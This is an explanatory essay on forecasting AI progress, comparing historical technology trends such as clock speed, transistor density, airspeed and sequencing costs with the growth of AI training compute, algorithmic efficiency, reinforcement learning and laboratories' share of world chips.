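Solar panels are a reasonable comparison for AI chips because both are standardised products with many manufacturing steps. In Lafond and colleagues' data, solar modules got 23 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, or about 11 per cent a year. If cumulative production of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales have, the same drop per doubling would make computing 29 per cent cheaper each year. A forecast that used solar's annual rate of 11 per cent would show a much slower fall. The 29 per cent figure assumes that chipmakers learn at the same rate as solar manufacturers, and it counts a better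 chip as more production.

The same reasoning fails for the price of a fixed AI capability, which Epoch AI estimates has fallen at least ninefold a year. At solar's learning rate, cumulative production would have to grow more than 300-fold in a year to produce that fall. Most of it must therefore have other causes, such as better algorithms that let a small model match an older large one. The limits also differ, because a solar panel can't cost less than its materials, while nobody knows how small a model could be and still do a given job.

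The price of a completed task is better compared to the price of a rooftop solar system than to the price of a solar panel. Malhotra places rooftop systems in a more customised category than panels because installers have to adapt the mounting and layout to each house. A company that buys AI similarly has to fit the model into its work and check the results. A forecast based on panel prices would apply the trend of the most standardised component to the whole cost. A token from a better model may also be worth more, whereas a watt of solar capacity is the same from one year to the next.

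### Comparing growth rates across technologies

Epoch AI compares the growth of AI training compute with the fastest years of three other expansions. The last two columns follow from Epoch's growth rates, except for the AI total, which is Epoch's projection from GPT-4 to 2030.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Total growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2-fold | 12 months | 128-fold |
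| Solar capacity | 2001–2010 | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 38-fold |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008–2015 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 4,300-fold |
| AI training compute | to 2030 | about 4-fold | 6 months | 10,000-fold |

Genome sequencing grew almost this fast for seven years, which is evidence against the claim that nothing can grow this fast for several years. But for the projection to hold, AI training compute would have to grow more than twice as much in total as sequencing did in its best years.

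It can't show whether AI will manage this, because the cases compare poorly with AI on the four questions. Mobile phones spread from person to person and could run out of new customers, which has no clear parallel in the size of a training run. The measures also differ, though less obviously, because solar capacity grows only when somebody installs more panels, while a training run can also grow when one company devotes a larger share of existing chips to it.

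Epoch AI's figures show how large this effect can be. Meta's Llama 3.1 run needed 27 megawatts, about 1 per cent of the 3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in North America at the end of 2023. For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that the leading company could devote about 26 per cent of US capacity to a single run. The larger share alone would allow a run nearly 30 times as large, equal to almost two and a half years of growth at fourfold a year. An increase in share this large can happen only once, because no company can use more than all of the capacity.

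The three earlier cases are all successes, and Epoch AI took the fastest stretch of each. Estimating how often such growth lasts would also require data on technologies that grew fourfold for two years and then stalled. Epoch AI doesn't use the comparison to make that estimate, and bases its forecast on power, chips, data and training speed. Because the table gives peak rates, growth in all three earlier cases was slower after the period ended, but the reasons can't be determined from the rates alone.

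## How earlier technology trends broke or lasted

Whether a trend lasts depends on what engineers can still improve and what buyers will still pay for. Processor clock speed is a good first example because the physics is well understood and the chip industry published detailed forecasts shortly before the trend stopped.

### Processor clock speed stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, gathered data on 790 processors. Clock speed rose about 200-fold between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, doubling every two to two and a half years, and then levelled off. Even in hindsight, sources differ by up to seven years on when the growth ended. *CPU DB* dates it to 2000, the magazine Asterisk to 2004, and Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026)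 to 2007.

Before the break, engineers could speed up chips without making them much hotter because they also lowered the voltage. Robert Dennard described this in 1974, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic. The power a chip uses per unit of area is proportional to

gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock speed × voltage².

A gate is a small circuit made of a few transistors, and its capacitance is the charge it takes per volt each time it switches. The table shows how each factor changes when engineers shrink every length on the chip by a factor of 1.4, which is roughly the change from one generation of chips to the next.

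| | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed | Voltage and clock stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If the voltage falls with each generation of chips, twice as many gates can run 1.4 times as fast in the same area and give off the same heat. If the voltage stays the same, power per unit area doubles every generation and is 16 times as high after four. Even with a fixed clock speed, power per unit area rises by 40 per cent a generation, as long as all the gates are in use.

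In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain why the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. Lowering both voltages saves power, but some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. By their figures, each cut of about 80 millivolts in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. The leakage depends on the ratio of the threshold to the thermal voltage, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Making transistors smaller doesn't help, because the thermal voltage depends on temperature, not the transistor's size.

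Some of the earlier growth in clock speed had also come from splitting the processor's work into more and shorter stages, which could not go on forever because each stage has to contain at least a few gates. The number of stages rose from two in the 80386 to more than 30 in a late Pentium 4. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as gate speeds, processors would have been running at about 500 megahertz when they wrote, instead of several gigahertz. Shorter stages accounted for most of the difference. The extra speed also required more power, and power per unit area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005.

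### What the industry forecast for clock speed

Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard noted the voltage problem in his original paper, about 30 years before it stopped the trend. By 2001 it was possible to estimate roughly when that would happen. Since the mid-1990s, the supply voltage had been about 10 volts per micrometre of feature size (the width of the smallest details on the chip). That ratio gives 1.3 volts for the 130-nanometre chips of 2001 and 0.3 volts for 32-nanometre chips four generations later. In *Keynote Transcript*, Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore (2003) told a conference of chip designers that digital circuits need at least a few hundred millivolts to overcome noise, and that he suspected a practical limit of around one volt. At two years a generation, the voltage could therefore keep falling for at most about eight years after 2001.

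The industry nevertheless expected clock speeds to keep rising. Chip companies coordinated their plans through a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The 1999 edition predicted 4.15 gigahertz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) shows that the next edition raised this to 5.2 gigahertz and predicted 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. Processors on sale in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz, so the forecast for that year was about seven times the actual speed.

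The roadmap did allow for a slowdown. Its figures double in three years at first and then in a little over four, compared with about two in the past. The engineers expected a slower exponential, but growth almost stopped. Later editions cut the expected growth to 8 per cent a year and then apparently to about 4, according to the LessWrong post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*

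Other people then treated the forecasts as data. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, from the website of Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, covers 1976 to 2016, but all its values from 2001 onwards come from the roadmap.

Computing power has kept growing in the roughly 20 years since clock speeds stalled, because designers put several processors on one chip. A forecast based only on clock speed would have missed this growth. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed with less energy, as long as the task can be split. Training an AI model is very easy to split. Asterisk reports that graphics chips, which developers use for AI, doubled their operations per second roughly every two years because of smaller transistors and more processing cores.

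### Transistor density kept rising as methods changed

In 1965, Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, from about 60 then to 60,000 ten years later. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, but only after another five years, because he had seen a new kind of memory chip in the laboratory. That chip never succeeded as a memory, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Extending the old rate for ten years from 1975 would have given a component count 32 times too high.

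The slower trend lasted. Danowitz and colleagues found that the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000 in the 25 years after the 80386, or one halving every 2.1 years. But engineers had to keep changing how they achieved this, and Moore listed several limits that he had wrongly expected to stop them:

- He thought that lines on a chip could not get much narrower than one micrometre, a couple of wavelengths of visible light. Manufacturers switched to ultraviolet light and learned to print lines narrower than its wavelength.
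- He calculated that insulating layers thinner than about 100 nanometres would be too uneven. The layers turned out to grow evenly through a chemical reaction, and by 2003 they were a couple of nanometres thick.
- He thought a million-dollar machine would be too expensive for the industry. By 2003 companies were paying over ten million, because the machines had become productive enough to be worth it.

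Engineers got past the first of these limits by using another kind of light and the third by using more productive machines. The second rested on a wrong assumption about how the layers form. Engineers could get around the thermal voltage only by running chips at very low temperatures. Forecasters can ask whether a proposed limit applies only to the present method or to every method that could do the job. The answer is often uncertain at the time. When Moore gave his one-volt estimate, he added that he had been wrong about many other suspected limits.

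Moore also named three methods he thought would come next: insulators made of a different material, transistors with a gate on three sides, and extreme ultraviolet light, which has less than a tenth of the wavelength then in use. He told the designers that "no exponential is forever" and that their job was to delay "forever". The industry adopted all three methods, the first in about 2007 and the last more than a decade later.

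Whether Moore's law has lasted also depends on the measure. Moore's original law was about the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor. By his estimate, the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to a five-millionth of a dollar over 35 years. Asterisk, using a consultancy's estimates, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since. On those figures, the trend in price ended more than a decade ago, though buyers willing to pay more could still get denser chips.

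### The airspeed record stopped in 1976

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of technology histories by a research group that studies the future of AI, covers the airspeed record from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until 1956. That year a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 miles per hour, about 19 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year.

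If that pace had lasted until 1976, the record would have reached about 3,700 miles per hour. It stopped at about 2,200 (3,500 kilometres per hour), so progress had slowed well before the last record, and a forecaster watching the yearly gains would have had some warning.

Physics only partly explains why the airspeed record stopped rising. Air-breathing jet engines have limits, but a rocket plane, the American X-15, flew at more than 4,500 miles per hour in 1967. It doesn't count for the record because a bomber carried it into the air, and its fuel lasted only a minute or two. Faster flight was possible but had few uses worth its cost. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that such missiles cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. This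 probably gave air forces less reason to pay for ever faster bombers. Civilian demand was also low, and only two airlines bought the supersonic Concorde.

### Sequencing sped up and nuclear construction got dearer

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001. The cost halved about every 20 months until late 2007, when laboratories began switching to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. For the next four years it halved about every five months. After that it fell more slowly than it had before the switch.

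| Date | Cost per genome | Halving time since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7 million | 20 months |
| January 2012 | $7,700 | 5 months |
| 2022 | $500 | 32 months |

Extrapolation failed in both directions. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2007 would have predicted a cost of more than a million dollars in 2012, about 150 times too high. A forecaster in 2012 who extended the trend of the four years after 2007 would have predicted less than a cent for 2022. The cost data up to 2007 showed no sign of the first break, but companies had already been selling the new machines for two or three years. The second break was also broadly foreseeable, since laboratories can replace an old method with a new one only once.

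In the United States, the cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity fell with the first reactors, then began to rise in the late 1960s and increased several-fold. Farmer and Lafond's example of forecasts that were too low by a factor of three for decades comes from this period. The usual explanations are that builders kept changing the design, regulators added safety requirements during construction, and delays increased the interest on loans. Reactors took so long to build that utilities had ordered many more before they saw the final bills for the early ones. From 1979, utilities placed no new orders for about three decades.

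### Forecasters expected solar power and birth rates to level off

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and expect a trend to level off when it doesn't. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with the forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook. In each edition, the agency forecast that installations would level off near their latest value, but they kept growing.

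This error builds up quickly. According to Epoch AI, solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year between 2001 and 2010. If yearly installations grow at that rate and a forecaster assumes they will stay constant, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five. Growth faced no obvious limit, since solar panels supplied well under 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2010 and their output could double many times before demand ran out. The agency presents its scenarios as the consequences of particular policies, not as predictions, but repeated underestimates are still a reason to adjust its next forecast upwards.

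Alexander also shows United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to flatten soon, partly because it had flattened in other countries, but the rates kept falling. The expectation had some basis, since a birth rate cannot fall below zero. Alexander thinks South Korea's rate may have stopped falling last year, while those of Colombia and Chile are still declining. He picked both examples to illustrate forecasts that a trend would bend sooner than it did, so they don't show how common this mistake is compared with the one in the chip roadmap.

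### Data-centre electricity in 1999 and after 2010

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet used 8 per cent of US electricity and that all computing equipment used 13 per cent. They considered it reasonable to project that half of the electric grid would power the digital economy within a decade, as quoted in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*. NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy offices, uses this projection as an example of poor forecasting, because data centres used about 2 per cent of US electricity in 2010. That figure leaves out computers in homes and offices, but including them would still leave the total far below half.

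Much of the error was in the starting point. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3 per cent of US electricity, including the power needed to manufacture it. Mills had assumed 1,000 watts for a computer and monitor that drew 150 to 200. A share that starts at 13 per cent can reach half of all electricity in ten years by growing 14 per cent a year, which may sound plausible, but one that starts at 3 per cent has to grow 32 per cent a year. Koomey also noted that growth in total electricity sales had slowed since 1995, just as internet use took off.

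Similar forecasts in the 2010s extrapolated from fast-growing market indicators, such as demand for data, and so predicted fast growth in electricity use too, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). Some claimed that data centres had doubled their electricity use in a decade and would triple or quadruple it in the next. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet and colleagues, 2020) combined newer data on the equipment and found much slower growth. Its estimates of worldwide use were 153 terawatt-hours in 2005 and 194 in 2010, according to Data Center Dynamics. By 2018 the total was about 205, as Axios' *Study* (2020) reports, only 6 per cent more than in 2010, although computing had grown by 550 per cent.

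The two figures imply that computing grew by about 26 per cent a year while the electricity needed per unit of computing fell by about 20 per cent a year. Total electricity use stayed nearly flat because these trends almost cancelled out. If the electricity needed per unit had fallen by only 10 per cent a year, total use would have doubled in little more than five years. *The World's Data Plan* (Tasoff, 2020) reports that the researchers warned industry and government against complacency. A flat trend therefore needs as much scrutiny as a rising one, especially now that AI has changed both how much computing is done and the equipment that does it.

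### Which limits ended the trends

Most of the breaks involved a price limit, often because a physical limit had made further progress expensive.

| Trend | What changed | Kind of limit | Warning beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock speed | Extra speed cost too much power once voltage stopped falling | Physical floor on voltage, which led to a price limit | Dennard's 1974 paper and rising power density |
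| Cost per transistor | Smaller features needed more expensive factories | Price limit | Rising price of lithography machines |
| Airspeed record | Few buyers had a use for more speed | Ceiling for jet engines and a price limit | Smaller gains before the last record |
| Sequencing cost after 2012 | Laboratories had finished switching machines | End of a one-off gain | The switch could happen only once |
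| US nuclear construction | Costs rose until utilities stopped ordering | Price limit | Cost of finished plants, which came years late |

None of these cases is a clear example of a growth-rate limit, although slow reactor construction comes close, so they provide little evidence about how such a limit would affect AI.

The warnings for clock speed and airspeed would have been easy to miss in a fitted curve. Dennard's warning about clock speed came from the physics of transistors, and the warning about airspeed came as much from the aircraft's lack of customers as from the record itself. A simple calculation can also show that a trend has to end. Moore extended the trends in the semiconductor industry's revenue and the world's economic output, and found that the lines crossed in 2017. Revenue growth therefore had to slow before then. The revenue curve alone would not have shown this limit,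 though the calculation could not show how much earlier the slowdown would come.

Warnings of limits have also been wrong, even when they rested on respected theory. Grace says physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new kind of superconductor that worked at about that temperature. Another worked above 90 kelvin a year later, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The theory described one mechanism for superconductivity, and the new materials didn't depend on it.

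### Sudden jumps, and how people choose the cases

Trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technological progress, partly to judge how likely one is in AI. For each technology, the researchers chose the straight line or exponential that best fit the historical data, then measured how many years ahead of that trend each new record came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 and had been growing by two units a year, and five years later it reached 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the new record came 95 years early.

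A study of 38 trends in 21 areas found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to a century or more. Many of these were in records too patchy to show a clear earlier trend. The researchers judged that only ten events had caused a clear departure from trend of a century or more. These include the first nuclear weapons, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, and the Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Twelve of the 38 trends contained such a jump.

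How many years ahead of the trend in ship size the Great Eastern was depends on the curve used. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that reflects this. That curve also predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Instead, the Great Eastern lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

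Large jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as its size or speed. Of these 16 trends, 11 had at least one jump of a century or more, while none of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had one. A builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun of the First World War shot 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but its shells carried a small payload and it could not hit a target smaller than a city. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, or in the error rate of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made neural networks popular in 2012.

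These percentages can't be used as the chance that an ordinary trend will jump. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and, according to Discover, offered $50 to $500 for good examples. The researchers therefore call their result a loose upper bound. They also looked only for progress that came ahead of the trend, so the study doesn't show how often trends stall.

The other cases have the same selection bias. People remember clock speed because it stopped improving, transistor density because it kept improving, and the solar forecasts because they were embarrassingly wrong. To learn how often a steady exponential breaks within five years, we would have to list every trend that looked steady at some past date, including the forgotten ones, and follow each of them forward. Farmer and Lafond came closest by testing forecasts from every possible starting year, but they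 had also excluded the technologies that never improved.

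## Which inputs drive AI progress

Clock speed rose mainly because engineers lowered the voltage and shortened the processor's stages, and each method had a limit that wasn't visible in the overall trend in clock speed. AI also progresses in several ways, as developers use more compute to train each model, find methods that need less compute, and let trained models use more compute on each answer. These sources of progress grow at different rates and can run out at different times, so a forecaster should estimate them separately.

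### The parts of training compute

For a developer that owns its chips,

training compute = spending × compute per dollar × share × length × utilisation.

Spending is what the developer has paid for its chips, and compute per dollar is how many operations per second each dollar buys. Share is the fraction of the chips used for one run, and length is the run's duration in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of their advertised speed that the chips achieve.

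A company that spends a billion dollars on H100 chips at $26,000 each gets about 38,000 of them. If it assigns half to one training run for 90 days, and they reach 30 per cent of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run uses about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is the product of these quantities, so their growth factors multiply too. If four of them each grew 1.5-fold a year and the others stayed constant, training compute would grow about fivefold a year.

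| Part | Growth per year | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023 to 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | recent years |
| Compute per dollar | 1.49-fold (1.36 to 1.66) | 2023 to 2025 |
| Share given to one run | unknown | |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold (1.3 to 1.5) | since 2020 |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold (4 to 6) | since 2020 |

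Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

Compute per dollar has risen in spurts. Epoch AI found that it barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use purchase prices and advertised speeds, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026, so the figure of 49 per cent a year may overstate how much compute the laboratories now get per dollar.

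The share of research compute that goes to final training runs is the least known part. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share was 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. With only one estimate per company, we can't calculate how fast the share is changing.

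If OpenAI's share had stayed constant, the other rates would multiply to 3 × 1.49 × 1.4, or about 6.3-fold a year. That is slightly above the range for leading models, perhaps because single runs now get a smaller share or because runs have stopped getting longer. If runs have stopped getting longer, the product is 4.5-fold, well within the range. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs have settled at about two months.

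It is unclear whether the fivefold trend has continued. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth at the old rate would have produced a run several times larger by autumn 2026. There may well have been one, but developers now rarely publish these figures, so outsiders mostly infer training compute from spending and chips. The long-term trend is better established. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010, and another Epoch AI series gives 4.4-fold.

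Length is the part with the clearest stopping point. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date gains time by starting early, but commits to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of G a year, a run of T years is worth

T · G^(−T),

which is largest when T = 1/ln G. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so G is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If the 1.4-fold trend continues, leading runs will reach that length around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth of fivefold a year would then fall to 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best length is under six months.

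### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute different models need to reach the same performance. If a new model matches last year's with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so if training compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

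Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the date to a scaling law and fitted it to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a gain of nearly threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) replaced prediction error with ability scores built from many benchmarks and put the gain at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls.

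| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to cut the compute needed 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 1.7 years |

Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Benchmark scores reflect what developers do after the main training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem, but prediction error on ordinary text doesn't reflect much of this work. Benchmark scores also improve when a model uses more compute on each answer, which isn't counted in its training compute.

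Catching up is also easier than getting there first. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, has some idea of how to reach it, and can train on a stronger model's answers without counting the compute that went into that model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The catch-up rate is the right one for a government that wants to know how soon many groups could train a model with some dangerous capability. Multiplying that rate by the growth in compute to forecast the best models would be a mistake, because the leading developer has nobody to copy.

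Epoch AI's estimate also has a wide range because compute has grown over time. A newer model is usually also a larger one, so it is hard to tell how much of its improvement came from better methods. Lafond and colleagues had the same trouble separating the effects of time and production. If every developer had used exactly five times as much compute each year, any division of the credit between compute and better methods would fit the data equally well. The estimates rely on exceptions, such as small recent models that match large old ones, and many of those were followers.

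### Better methods also depend on compute

Algorithmic efficiency may not keep growing if chips run short, although forecasters often treat it as a separate source of growth. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes less than 100-fold to specific innovations. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature for less than another tenfold.

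The researchers found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. They trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to large models brought the total gain to 6,930-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. That estimate goes far beyond the scale of the experiments, but the transformer's growing advantage explains why the gains had seemed so small in small models.

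For example, take two invented exponents and suppose the loss falls as C^(−0.04) with an old design and as C^(−0.05) with a new one, where C is compute, and that the two perform equally well at some small scale. With k times that compute, the new design matches the old one with k^1.25 times, so the old design needs k^0.25 times as much compute as the new one. That advantage is tenfold when k is 10,000 and 100-fold when k is 100 million. If developers multiply their compute by five each year, measured efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year without any new inventions, but this gain stops growing when their compute does.

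Finding new methods also takes compute. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research in 2024 as on final training runs. Epoch AI cites some evidence that new methods rely on growing compute, though it calls this a key uncertainty. This would be consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that steady progress in chips required more and more researchers. But developers can test many ideas on small models, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, and choosing better ideas to test could make a fixed budget go further.

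Suppose growth in training compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. If methods still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If progress in methods slows in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, methods improve 1.9-fold a year and effective compute grows 4.7-fold. Neither extreme is likely to be right, but forecasters who use the first without saying so ignore the dependence of methods on compute that Gundlach and colleagues found.

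### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model evaluates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to reason step by step. The method uses compute to generate training data. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 using tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data, from which the model generated trillions of tokens.

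The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains will take far more compute to extend. He used OpenAI's charts for o1, which plot its score on a mathematics exam against the logarithm of compute. By his reading, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, and the same gain from reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase. He also drew on estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. On these figures, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a million-fold to produce an improvement like that between earlier generations of GPT models.

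According to Ord, scaling up reinforcement learning has still been worthwhile because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning makes up 1 per cent of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once it makes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Inference has a different drawback. Developers pay for it with every answer, so a model that needs ten times as many tokens to solve a problem costs ten times as much to run.

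One reply is that Ord's exchange rate is too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times as much compute for training cuts the inference compute needed for the same results by a factor of about ten. At that rate, a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A developer can therefore offset rising inference costs by training a better model. Epoch AI expects laboratories to keep increasing both, and reports that inference has recently taken 60 to 80 per cent of their compute.

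Inference is also getting more efficient. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. This efficiency also helps reinforcement learning, since most of its compute goes to generating attempts. Ord's slopes come from one early reasoning model on one exam, so they may not hold for later methods or other kinds of work.

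None of these replies changes the fact that compute for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total compute only while it was a tiny part of the budget. Some of the fast progress since late 2024 probably came from that one-off expansion. Ord's argument therefore supports a slowdown more than a halt, and the size of the slowdown depends on exchange rates that nobody has measured well. Demand for inference may also leave fewer chips for training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

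### How fast the world's AI compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A chip with 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

Computing capacity sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Other recent figures don't point to a slowdown. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

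The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, including about 13 million in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they add 33 million and the stock grows 2.7-fold. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock grows just under 2.6-fold, and its growth rate gradually approaches that of sales. The 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured in the latest year fits this pattern. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the surge of 2023, so it is too high to extrapolate.

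The 2.5-fold growth in sales is also consistent with the figures for compute per dollar and spending. If compute per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to account for the rest, and Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70 per cent a year.

### When laboratories run out of other people's chips

Leading laboratories have been increasing their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown, which they can do only by taking a larger share of that supply. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at that point. Other companies used the rest for purposes such as recommending posts and advertisements, running openly available models, and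 cloud customers' own projects.

If a group starts with a share s and grows by a factor of g a year while the total grows by G, it reaches 100 per cent after

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g/G)

years. With a share of 25 per cent, fourfold growth and a total that grows 2.5-fold, t is 2.9 years. The table sets the world total at 100 to begin with.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
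| World total | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Laboratories | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Laboratories' share of the total | 25% | 40% | 64% | 102% |
| Their share of chips added that year | | 50% | 80% | 128% |

The last row shows that the laboratories would need more chips than the world adds in the third year (2028, if the count starts at the end of 2025), so the shortage would begin sooner than the formula suggests. They could make up the difference only by taking over chips that other companies already use. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, but a deal between two laboratories doesn't raise the laboratories' combined share. Outbidding Meta's advertising business for its chips would be more expensive.

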